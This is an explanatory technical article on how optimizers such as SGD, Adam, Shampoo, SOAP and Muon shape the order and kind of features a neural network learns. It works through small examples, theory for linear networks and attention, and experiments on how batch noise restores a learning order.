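# How the choice of optimizer changes which features neural networks learn, and in what order

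## How optimizers turn a gradient into a weight change

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and most of them sit in rectangular tables, the weight matrices. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them over many small steps. At each step the computer runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures the error with a single number, the loss, and works out the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The optimizer is the rule that turns this gradient into a change of the weights.

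Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam (2014) and its variant AdamW rescale each weight's step separately. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon treat a weight matrix as one object and rescale the step along directions within it.

These rules can produce different trained models, although most comparisons measure how fast they lower the loss. The results can differ because a modern network is overparameterized, meaning it has more weights than its training examples can determine. For example, consider a model that predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained on one example with input (3, 1) and target 4. Every pair of weights with $3w_1+w_2=4$ has zero loss, including (1.2, 0.4), (1, 1) and (0, 4), but on a new input (0, 1) those three models predict 0.4, 1 and 4. The training data give no reason to prefer one of them, so the result depends on the path training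 takes. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves only along the direction (3, 1), because the gradient is always a multiple of the input, and it stops at (1.2, 0.4). From the same start, a rule that moves both weights by equal amounts stops at (1, 1). Researchers call such a preference among equally good fits the implicit bias of the training method.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a small network with SGD and with a simplified Muon. Both optimizers reached the minimum training loss, but only the SGD-trained network gave correct answers for input-output combinations missing from the training set.

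When different optimizers train the same network to the same loss on the same data, which features does the network learn with each optimizer, and in what order? Do those differences affect how the network behaves on new data, or what researchers can learn by looking inside it?

### Features and singular directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally and can use for its output, such as the texture of fur in a photograph or the language of a sentence. Nobody can simply read a deep network's features from its weights, so theorists often work with linear models, where a feature is defined exactly as one singular direction of the map from input to output.

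Singular directions come from a decomposition that exists for every matrix,

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each term maps one input direction $v_i$ to one output direction $u_i$ and scales it by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. In matrix form, $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, with the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$.

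The gradient of a weight matrix is a matrix of the same shape, so it has singular directions too. For a layer that computes $y=Wx$, each training example contributes the product $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ records how the loss changes with the layer's output. A pattern that occurs in many examples, or that comes with a large error, adds up to a large singular value. A rare pattern leaves a small one. How an optimizer treats large and small singular values thus affects how quickly a network picks up common and rare patterns. (In a deep network, a singular direction of one layer's gradient need not match anything a person would name as a feature. The correspondence is exact only in special linear cases.)

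One small gradient is enough to tell the rules apart:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5.5&4.5\\4.5&5.5\end{pmatrix}=10\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are 10 and 1. The strong direction responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the weak direction responds to their difference. We assume that this is the first gradient of training, and we leave out the learning rate $\eta$, which scales every step.

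### SGD with momentum

SGD usually runs with momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients that smooths out the noise of small batches:

$$M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta M_t .$$

On the example, the step is $G$ itself. SGD moves the weights ten times as far in the strong direction as in the weak one, preserving the relative sizes in the gradient. Momentum combines all past gradients into one sum, so SGD loses the detail of their history. A weight whose gradient is a steady 0.1 gets the same step as one whose gradient swings wildly around an average of 0.1.

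SGD's update also doesn't depend on how a layer's coordinates are rotated. Rotating the layer's inputs and outputs, taking an SGD step and rotating back gives the same weight change as taking the step in the original coordinates.

### Adam and AdamW

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

$$M_t=\beta_1M_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)G_t,\qquad V_t=\beta_2V_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)G_t^2,$$

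$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The squares, the root and the division all work entry by entry. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With the default settings, $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the first average covers about the last ten steps and the second about the last thousand.

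Because the gradient appears in both the numerator and the denominator, its scale cancels. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 and one whose gradient is always 1,000 both move by about $\eta$ per step. The step size still depends on how steady the gradient is. If a weight's gradient flips between +1 and −1, the average in the numerator stays near zero while the denominator stays at 1, so the weight hardly moves. Kingma and Ba call this ratio a signal-to-noise ratio, but warn that they use the term loosely.

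Adam discards the size of each gradient entry but keeps its sign and how consistent it is across steps. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that without averaging, only the sign remains, since $G/\sqrt{G^2}=\operatorname{sign}(G)$. This rule is called sign descent. Adam's first step is also sign descent (up to $\epsilon$), because the bias-corrected averages then equal $G$ and $G^2$.

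All four entries of the example are positive, so the step is

$$\operatorname{sign}(G)=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has singular values 2 and 0. The strong direction moves and the weak one does not move at all. The weak direction did leave its mark on $G$, in the difference between 5.5 and 4.5, but that difference is too small to flip a sign, and the sign is all that survives.

If we describe the same layer in rotated coordinates, using the sum and difference of its inputs and likewise of its outputs, the gradient becomes $\operatorname{diag}(10,1)$. Sign descent turns this into $\operatorname{diag}(1,1)$, so both directions move equally, even though the data and the loss are unchanged. Whether Adam favors strong directions or evens them out therefore depends on how the directions lie relative to the coordinates of the weight matrix. The same dependence may explain outlier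 features, which are single coordinates of a network's activations that grow far larger than the rest. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) reduced these features by training with SOAP instead of Adam.

AdamW changes how Adam handles weight decay, the practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step to discourage large ones. With SGD, an engineer can get this effect by adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that the trick fails with Adam. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same running scale as the rest, so weights with large typical gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW takes the decay out of the division:

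$$W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)W_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay, and every weight shrinks at the same rate. In image classification, AdamW had about 15% lower test error than Adam with the penalty. The part of the step that comes from the loss is the same as Adam's, so AdamW discards the same information.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Adam keeps one scale per weight and takes no account of how weights vary together. A rule that tracked every pair of weights in an $m\times n$ matrix would need a table of $m^2n^2$ numbers, which for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix is a trillion. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, found a cheaper substitute: one table for the rows and one for the columns, $m^2+n^2$ numbers in all, or two million for the same matrix. The rule is

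$$L_t=L_{t-1}+G_tG_t^\top,\qquad R_t=R_{t-1}+G_t^\top G_t,$$

and with the updated tables the weights change by

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}.$$

$L$ and $R$ record which combinations of rows and of columns have had large gradients so far. Multiplying the gradient by their inverse roots shrinks those combinations and enlarges the others.

If Shampoo has no history beyond the current gradient, the rule simplifies. Put $G=U\Sigma V^\top$ into the formula. Then $GG^\top=U\Sigma^2U^\top$, and its inverse fourth root is $U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top$. The same holds on the right with $V$, and the step becomes

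$$U\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top=UV^\top .$$

The singular values cancel and only the directions remain. In the example, the strong direction's singular value goes from 10 to $10/(\sqrt{10}\cdot\sqrt{10})=1$ and the weak one's stays at 1, so the step is the identity matrix.

This cancellation depends on the exponent of 1/4 in the original paper. Practical versions of Shampoo often use 1/2 instead. With a history of one gradient, that reduces the strong direction to $10/(10\cdot10)=0.1$ and leaves the weak one at 1, so the weak direction moves ten times as far. Real runs accumulate or average over many gradients, so neither calculation describes them exactly. Shampoo then scales down each direction according to its past strength, so a direction that was strong for a thousand steps but is faint in the current gradient gets a small step.

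SOAP combines Shampoo's tables with Adam's averages. In *SOAP*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) start from a proof that an idealized Shampoo with exponent 1/2 is equivalent to running Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, in rotated coordinates given by the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$. They then replace Adafactor with Adam. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) describes the resulting method as rotating the gradient, applying Adam, and rotating back.

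$$G'=Q_L^\top GQ_R,\qquad N'=\mathrm{Adam}(G'),\qquad N=Q_LN'Q_R^\top,\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta N .$$

The rotations $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are expensive to compute, so SOAP refreshes them only every so often, while Adam's averages update at every step.

In the example, the rotated gradient is the $\operatorname{diag}(10,1)$ from above. Adam turns it into $\operatorname{diag}(1,1)$, and rotating back gives the identity. Like Adam, SOAP discards the size of each entry, but it first chooses coordinates that suit the gradients. If both rotations are the identity, SOAP is the same as Adam. With a longer gradient history, the rotated gradient is no longer diagonal, and SOAP's step is only roughly equal in size across directions.

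### Muon

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon optimizer*, published a rule that reaches the even step without any stored tables of rows and columns. Muon forms the momentum of SGD and replaces it by the nearest orthogonal matrix:

$$M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad M_t=U_t\Sigma_tV_t^\top,\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,U_tV_t^\top .$$

(A matrix that is not square is called "orthogonal" here if its rows or its columns are perpendicular and have length one.) In the example, the step is the identity, so both directions move equally. Shampoo without accumulated history gives the same $UV^\top$, except that Muon adds momentum first. Theorists usually drop the momentum and study spectral descent, which computes $UV^\top$ from the raw gradient.

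Computing an exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates it. It divides the matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then applies a polynomial five times. Each application keeps the singular directions the same and changes each singular value $x$ to $3.4445x-4.7750x^3+2.0315x^5$. In the example, the two values start at 0.995 and 0.0995, a ratio of ten to one, and end at 0.70 and 0.71, which are nearly equal though not exactly 1. Very small singular values remain small because five rounds can increase a value at most about 485-fold, so one that starts at 0.0001 ends below 0.05.

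Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, describe the operation as removing the singular values and preserving only the directions, and they list several large language models now trained with Muon. Muon therefore discards the information that makes SGD favor strong directions. A small singular value can come from a rare but real pattern or from noise that momentum has not averaged away, and Muon takes a step of about the same size in either case. Unlike Adam, it has no second average to help distinguish a steady direction from an erratic one.

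Like SGD, Muon gives the same step in any rotated coordinates: a rotation changes $U$ and $V$, and rotating back restores them.

### Steepest descent under different measures of size

SGD, sign descent and Muon look like unrelated recipes, but they solve the same problem. Each one looks for the step that lowers the loss most for its size, and they differ in how they measure size. Bernstein and Newhouse state the problem as

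$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \langle G,\Delta W\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the change in loss that the gradient predicts for the step $\Delta W$. The second penalizes large steps, where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty and the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ measures the step's size. If the norm is the root of the summed squares of all entries (the Frobenius norm), the best step is a multiple of $G$, as in gradient descent. If the norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, the best step is a multiple of $\operatorname{sign}(G)$. If the norm is the largest singular value (the spectral norm), the best step is a multiple of $UV^\top$.

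The example confirms this. Scale each of the three steps to size 1 under each norm and compute the predicted fall in the loss:

| Step | Largest entry = 1 | Frobenius norm = 1 | Spectral norm = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (a multiple of $G$) | 18.4 | **10.05** | 10.1 |
| Sign descent (all ones) | **20** | 10 | 10 |
| Muon (the identity) | 11 | 7.8 | **11** |

Each rule scores highest in its own column, though sometimes by a small margin. Under the spectral norm, Muon's step scores 11 and the all-ones step scores 10, even though Muon's step moves fully along the weak direction and the all-ones step doesn't move along it at all. Steps that reduce the loss by almost the same amount can therefore lead the network to learn quite different things.

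It makes sense to measure a step by its spectral norm because this is the most the step can change a layer's output for an input of unit length. Bernstein and Newhouse prove that for a linear model with squared error and inputs of fixed length, the loss after a step is at most the old loss, plus the predicted change, plus a constant times the squared spectral norm of the step. Minimizing that bound gives spectral descent. They find a weaker motive for measuring a step by its largest entry, as sign descent does. The largest entry of the whole network is also the largest of the layers' largest entries. Because of this coincidence, sign descent respects the network's structure of layers and matrices, which measuring by the largest entry seems to "throw away", and gives every matrix a step of comparable size. They suggest that this may be a major reason why Adam beats SGD on language models.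 *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) repeats the suggestion and adds that gradient sizes vary greatly from layer to layer in such models.

The equivalences hold for the rules without their running averages, and Bernstein and Newhouse concede that the exact role of the averages is perhaps still open. This matters because, according to *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026), Shampoo and SOAP also use past gradients to adapt to the variance of the gradients, and this adaptation proved essential to their performance in experiments from 2025. Results for spectral descent are therefore a good guide to Muon but a poorer one to Shampoo or SOAP as engineers run them. However, the exact solution of the minimization shrinks as the gradient shrinks, whereas Muon's step stays about the same size until the engineer lowers the learning rate.

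### The weights that Muon leaves to Adam

Few networks train on Muon alone. Jordan and colleagues recommend it only for a network's internal matrices, with AdamW for embeddings (the table that turns each word or word fragment into a vector), the final layer that produces the predictions, and all scalar and vector parameters. Scalars and vectors have no singular directions for Muon to even out. Embeddings and final layers are matrices, but Xu notes that they behave differently from the internal ones, because a batch touches the rows of an embedding table very unevenly and the gradients of output layers have high variance. In SOAP, Vyas and colleagues also use AdamW for vectors, and they leave any very large side of a matrix unrotated, as in the first and last layers of a language model.

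In a network described as Muon-trained, AdamW has still trained the input embeddings and the output layer. An experiment that compares "Muon" with "AdamW" therefore usually compares a mix of the two optimizers with AdamW alone, and any effect that arises in the embeddings can persist after the switch to Muon.

The mixture also raises a problem of scale, because Muon's changes to individual weights get smaller as matrices get larger, while Adam's do not. This happens because the entries of an $A\times B$ orthogonal matrix have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, offers an option that multiplies Muon's step by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which brings the typical change to 0.2 times the learning rate and lets engineers reuse settings they had tuned for AdamW. Without such matching, a difference in results between two optimizers may be due to their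 step sizes.

### Simplicity bias, spurious features and effective rank

The ten-to-one step of SGD suggests that a network will learn strong features early and weak ones late. Researchers call this simplicity bias, but they use the term in two senses. In the first, which Dragutinović and colleagues mostly use, the network learns simple or strong features first, and the function it computes grows more complex in stages. The second describes the finished network, which may rely on the simple feature alone even though other features predict the label just as well. A network can be biased in the first sense but not the second if training runs long enough for the weak features to catch up.

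Either bias is harmful when the simple feature is spurious, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but not where people later use the model. Dragutinović and colleagues give as examples a scanner's imprint on a medical image and the background in a photograph of a bird. They define spurious features as simple, but a misleading feature can also be faint. A preference for strong features then helps the network avoid learning it, while a rule that takes equally large steps in weak and strong directions makes the network more likely to learn it.

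To compare trained networks, researchers also need a number for how many directions a matrix really uses. The ordinary rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so the example has rank 2 although one direction dominates. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed a continuous version. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares $p_k$, and take the exponential of their entropy:

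$$\operatorname{erank}(A)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and it equals the ordinary rank when all nonzero singular values are the same. Rotating or rescaling the matrix does not change it. In the example, the SGD step has an effective rank of 1.36, sign descent's all-ones step has 1, and Muon's identity step has 2.

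Some papers compute the shares from squared singular values, as Ruan and colleagues do for a network's activations. Squaring gives more weight to the dominant direction, so the same SGD step has an effective rank of 1.06 by their formula. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula.

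## Theory: the order in which features are learned

Theorists can calculate the order of learning exactly for a two-layer linear network, which computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. Although this network can represent only linear maps, its two weight matrices are multiplied together, so each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's current weights. This is enough to produce delays and sudden jumps in learning like those in larger networks.

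Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Up to a constant, the mean squared error is then

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\lVert W_2W_1-C\rVert_F^2,\qquad C=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i^\top ,$$

and training amounts to copying the matrix $C$ into the product $W_2W_1$. Each singular direction of $C$ is one feature. Its singular value $\lambda$ is the strength of the feature in the data, and $\theta$ is the strength that the network has learned so far. Learning of that feature is complete when $\theta=\lambda$.

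Three assumptions reduce the problem to one number per feature. The singular directions of both layers line up with each other and with those of $C$ (alignment). Both layers have the same strength, $a=\sqrt\theta$, along each direction (balance). All strengths start close to zero (small initialization).

### Gradient flow learns strong features first

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each layer's gradient is the remaining error times the strength of the other layer, so $da/dt=a(\lambda-\theta)$. Since $\theta=a^2$, this gives $d\theta/dt=2\theta(\lambda-\theta)$, and a change in the unit of time removes the 2:

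$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(\lambda-\theta).$$

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves these dynamics. A feature grows exponentially at first, at rate $\lambda$, and levels off as it approaches its full strength. If a strong feature with $\lambda=4$ and a weak one with $\lambda=1$ both start at $\theta=0.01$, the strong one reaches half its final strength at time 1.50 and the weak one at 4.60.

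Training almost stops after the network learns the strong feature and before it learns the weak one. At that point, its product matrix has singular values 4 and 0. Both layers are zero along the weak direction, so each layer's gradient there is an error multiplied by zero. The whole gradient vanishes even though the loss could still fall, so this is a saddle point. In practice the weak feature starts slightly above zero, so training passes close to the saddle and slows down instead of stopping. This causes the long plateaus followed by rapid transitions to lower error that Saxe and colleagues describe. A smaller initial value lengthens the plateau. With $\theta=0.000001$, the two half times are 3.80 and 13.82.

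With many features, training moves from one saddle to the next and adds a feature each time, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle learning. Every intermediate network has low rank, so training has a simplicity bias, in that the learned function grows more complex in stages.

The order depends on the layers multiplying each other. A single layer trained on the same whitened data follows $d\theta/dt=\lambda-\theta$, so when both features start at zero, they reach half their final strength at the same time, $t\approx 0.69$.

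### Full-batch spectral descent learns all features at the same rate

Spectral descent sets every nonzero singular value of each layer's gradient to 1. Each layer then moves at a constant speed along every direction that still has an error, $da/dt=\operatorname{sign}(\lambda-\theta)$. With the same change of time unit as before,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt\theta\,\operatorname{sign}(\lambda-\theta).$$

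In the example, the strong feature now reaches half strength at time 2.63 and the weak one at 1.21. Times under the two rules, such as 1.50 and 2.63, can't be compared, because steps shrink with the gradient under one rule but not the other. Only the order of the two features under each rule is meaningful. The weak feature finishes first because its final strength is lower. Until it finishes, both features have exactly the same strength in the network.

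Gradient flow thus passes near a network with singular values 4 and 0, whereas spectral descent passes through one with singular values 1 and 1. Spectral descent doesn't slow down near a saddle, because its steps don't shrink when the gradient does. The starting point also has little effect on the timing. From $\theta=0.000001$, the half times are 2.83 and 1.41.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) derived this behavior earlier in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, for data that need not be white. In their main model, each feature belongs to a class of examples, and some classes are more common than others. With three classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and the noise level they simulated, their formula for a single layer gives learning times of about 80, 71 and 62 steps respectively, so the rarest class is finished first. Gradient descent instead learns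 the most common class fastest. With enough training, both rules reach the same weights in this model. The difference in order matters if training stops early, or if the data don't determine the final solution.

### Alignment and balance under Muon

The equations above assume that the layers are aligned, but real training starts from random weights. When gradient descent starts from small weights, the layers align on their own early in training, while the loss is still almost flat. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) examines whether this also happens with Muon, using spectral descent to fit the product of two trainable matrices to a fixed matrix.

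They found that alignment does occur, at a speed that depends on the target. If the layers are wide enough to represent the whole target, the mismatch between the two layers falls roughly with the fourth power of time. If the layers are narrower, the mismatch between the product and the target falls more slowly, roughly as

$$(t/\alpha)^{-2(1-1/s)} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights (or the learning rate, if that is larger) and $s$ is the ratio between the strengths of two competing features. At $t=100\alpha$ and up to constant factors, this leaves a mismatch of about 0.001 when one feature is four times as strong as the other, but 0.43 when it is only 10% stronger. The network therefore separates features of clearly different strength quickly, while features of similar strength stay mixed for a long time. Rhee and colleagues derived these rates in toy cases with one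 or two features and checked them by simulation. They say plainly that they have not proved them in general.

After alignment, the simulations match the simple theory. With a target of 32 singular values, Muon increased all of them together, and the smallest stopped growing first.

Muon learns features in a different order from gradient flow, but it also leaves the two layers nearly balanced when the initial weights are small. Let $p$ and $q$ be the strengths of the two layers along one direction. Gradient flow keeps $p^2-q^2$ constant, whereas Muon keeps $p-q$ constant once the layers are aligned. If a feature has strength 1 and the layers start at 0.3 and 0.1, they end at about 1.02 and 0.98 under gradient flow, and at about 1.10 and 0.90 under Muon. Muon preserves more of the initial imbalance, but under both rules the final imbalance approaches zero as the initial weights are made smaller.

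Near the end of training, Muon's constant speed makes each new step overshoot a finished feature's target by a fixed amount, so the feature's strength swings back and forth around the target until the learning rate is lowered. Dragutinović and colleagues saw the same swings in their simulations. Once a weak feature was almost complete, orthogonalization scaled up the small remaining error in its direction to a full-sized step. Adding momentum did not remove the swings.

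### Attention heads

Dragutinović and colleagues extended the comparison to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head has key and query weights, which determine how much each position contributes, and value weights, which determine what it contributes.

They analyzed linear attention, a simplified version of attention without the usual nonlinear step, on a regression task. Each training sequence contains input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, which changes from sequence to sequence. The layer must infer the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new input. They solved the case with one head for each direction in the input space, each initially aligned with its direction. For a given head, let $\nu$ be the variance of the inputs along its direction, and let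 $\epsilon$ be its tiny initial strength.

Under gradient flow, a head stays near zero for about $1/(\nu^2\epsilon)$ time units and then grows suddenly. With $\epsilon=0.01$, this delay is about 6 time units for a head with $\nu=4$ and about 100 for a head with $\nu=1$, so the heads grow one by one. The delays are longer than in the linear network because three weights multiply each other instead of two.

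Under spectral descent, all heads grow at the same rate from the beginning. For long sequences, they finish at times proportional to $\nu^{-1/3}$, which gives relative times of 0.63 and 1 for the same two heads. The head for the high-variance direction finishes first, the reverse of the order in the two-layer linear network. The regression task requires the layer to divide by the input variance, so a high-variance direction needs a smaller weight. In both networks, features grow together, and the order in which they finish depends on the size of the weights that the task requires.

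The alignment assumption is harder to defend here than in matrix factorization. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that spectral descent grows a head equally along every input direction, so a head that starts unaligned doesn't drift toward a single direction. They did not fully analyze that case, but in simulations without the assumption the heads still grew together. The theorem also uses a compact form of the weights, which changes the path of spectral descent but not that of gradient flow. Simulations with the ordinary weights gave the same result. In later experiments, they tested whether joint learning hurts generalization in a small transformer.

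### How small-batch noise brings back the order

All the results for spectral descent so far use the exact gradient. Engineers train on small batches, which give a noisy gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that this noise can make networks learn the strong features first again.

The reason is easiest to see for a single direction, where orthogonalization keeps only the gradient's sign. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The noisy gradient is positive in 54% of steps and negative in 46%, so the average sign is 0.08. If the true gradient is 0.4, the shares are 66% and 34%, and the average is 0.31. Each step still has size 1, but steps along a direction with a small gradient mostly cancel. Over many steps, the movement is nearly proportional to the true gradient, so it again reflects the gradient's size, which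 taking the sign had removed. With gradient descent, by contrast, the noise averages to zero and doesn't change the expected step.

Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction, and has variance $\sigma^2\mathcal L$, so that it shrinks along with the loss. The expected growth of a feature is then

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau}=\sqrt\theta\;\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\lambda-\theta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2\mathcal L}}\right),$$

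where erf is a smooth version of the sign function. For strong noise it is close to a straight line, and after another change of clock the equation becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt\theta\,(\lambda-\theta).$$

This step depends on the noise shrinking as the loss falls. The errors therefore never become large relative to the noise, and the straight-line approximation holds until the end of training. If the noise had a fixed size, the approximation would hold only if the noise were strong enough to dominate the dynamics.

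In the example, the strong feature now reaches half strength at 0.83 and the weak one at 1.56. The order is the same as under gradient flow, but the separation is much smaller. The last column of the table shows this in a way that doesn't depend on the clock:

| Rule | Strong feature at half strength | Weak feature at half strength | Share of the weak feature learned when the strong one is at half strength |
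|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, 2 layers | 1.50 | 4.60 | 4% |
| Spectral descent, full batch, 2 layers | 2.63 | 1.21 | 100% |
| Spectral descent, strong noise, 2 layers | 0.83 | 1.56 | 23% |
| Spectral descent, strong noise, 20 layers | 1.38 | 4.07 | 5% |

With two layers, noise makes the strong feature start developing earlier, but the features still develop largely at the same time. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that this equation does not reproduce the pronounced delays they observed when they trained a real network on small batches, and they suspect that their noise model is too simple.

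More layers increase the separation. For $L$ layers, the equation is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta^{1-1/L}(\lambda-\theta),$$

and as $L$ grows it approaches the gradient flow of a two-layer network. Without noise, depth has the opposite effect. Vasudeva and colleagues found that finishing times under full-batch spectral descent scale with the $L$-th root of the feature's target strength. For strengths of 4 and 1, the strong feature takes four times as long as the weak one with one layer, twice as long with two and only 1.07 times as long with 20. A deep network trained by spectral descent should therefore be especially sensitive to batch size: on exact gradients it would complete all features at almost the same moment, and on very noisy ones it would learn them nearly one at a time.

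Jacobs and Burkholz show that the noise can have any symmetric distribution, not just a Gaussian, if its density is smooth and positive around zero. Its variance can even be infinite. For Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces enormous values, the average sign is $\tfrac2\pi\arctan(a/\gamma)$, where $a$ is the true gradient and $\gamma$ is the scale of the noise. This is again proportional to $a$ when $a$ is small. An enormous gradient does no more harm than any other because the step still has size 1. Plain gradient descent, whose steps grow with the gradient, became unstable when Jacobs and Burkholz added Cauchy noise to a small two-layer model. This is relevant to language models, where researchers have observed heavy-tailed gradient noise.

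### Noise and the choice between solutions

When the data leave several solutions open, noise also affects which one training reaches. Jacobs and Burkholz worked this out for diagonal linear networks, in which each weight $\theta_j$ of a linear model is a product of $L$ trainable numbers. For these networks, spectral descent is the same as sign descent. With strong noise and a very small start, training ends at the solution that fits the data with the smallest value of

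$$\sum_j|\theta_j|^{1+1/L}.$$

This is the meaning of $L_{1+1/L}$ regularization. In the earlier model with two weights and the single constraint $3w_1+w_2=4$, gradient descent directly on the weights stops at (1.2, 0.4). Minimizing the sum above for two layers, where the exponent is 3/2, gives (1.29, 0.14). As the number of layers grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the solution approaches (1.33, 0), which uses only one weight. Gradient flow in a diagonal network favors solutions with few nonzero weights at any depth of two or more layers, whereas noisy sign descent develops this bias only gradually as the network gets deeper.

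They tested the prediction on a problem with 40 training examples and 100 weights, only five of which should be nonzero. With 20 layers, full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss but spread the solution over many weights and missed the right answer. Training on one example at a time recovered the five correct weights, and so did full-batch training with artificial Gaussian or Cauchy noise. With two layers, the noisy runs came closer to the right answer than the full-batch run but did not reach it, as expected from an exponent of 3/2. The runs with artificial noise make the test convincing because they differ from the plain full-batch run only in the noise.

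### Tests in matrix factorization and transformers

Jacobs and Burkholz also trained a two-layer linear network on whitened data with five features. Full-batch Muon without momentum learned the features in parallel, while Muon with a batch of one example learned them in sequence. The result held when they added momentum and when they changed the learning rate. This confirms the theory in the setting it describes, although a batch of one gives the noisiest gradients possible.

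The transformer experiments measured the effective rank of the trained weights instead of the order of learning. They used Muon to train DeiT-small, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection at batch sizes from 256 to 6,144. Smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at all three learning rates tested. The effective rank of the matrix that combines query and key weights also rose with batch size, by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. Larger batches tended to reduce accuracy.

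The language model results are much weaker. They trained a Llama-type model with 162 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and added up the effective ranks of all its linear layers:

| Batch size (sequences) | Total effective rank, fixed learning rate | Total effective rank, scaled learning rate | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 40.79% |
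| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 | 40.48% | 40.71% |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 | 40.18% | 40.78% |

Quadrupling the batch size raised the total by 0.6% with a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate was scaled with the batch size. The change is tiny but probably real, since it is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Accuracy stayed the same with the scaled learning rate.

The results of these runs could also have other explanations. At a fixed number of tokens, a batch four times as large means a quarter as many steps, so the weights may have had less time to move away from their random starting values, which have a high effective rank. The transformer runs all used Muon, so they can't show whether SGD or AdamW would have produced the same trend. And the effective rank of a finished model doesn't directly measure the order in which it learned its features. The transformer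 results are consistent with the theory, but the matrix factorization and diagonal network experiments support it far better.

### Noise that has the shape of the data

How much order the noise restores depends on its shape. In *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a single weight matrix whose gradient is much weaker than the noise, which is equally strong in all directions. They proved that Muon's average step is then proportional to the gradient, so SGD with a suitable learning rate would take the same average step. This supports and even strengthens the mechanism of Jacobs and Burkholz. In their two-layer model, the noise enters through the product of the layers, so the other layer's strength multiplies both the gradient and the noise in each layer, and this common factor doesn't affect the sign. If equal noise were added to each layer separately,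 the result of Chen and colleagues would make each layer's average step proportional to its own gradient. The features would then follow the gradient-flow equation, $\theta(\lambda-\theta)$, with its long pauses.

Real batch noise is not equal in all directions, however. It comes from the same examples as the signal, so it is strongest where the data vary most, and a feature that is absent from a batch contributes neither signal nor noise. Chen and colleagues therefore also analyzed a model that memorizes two associations of different frequency, trained by Muon without momentum. They found an exact threshold for the batch size,

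$$B_{\text{bal}}=\frac{\log 2}{-\log(1-p_{\min})}\approx\frac{0.69}{p_{\min}},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarer association. At this size, half of all batches contain the rare association at least once. If it makes up 1% of the data, the threshold is 69 examples. With batches of 10, the network's preference for the right answer grows more than nine times as fast for the common association as for the rare one. With batches above 69, the two grow at the same long-run rate.

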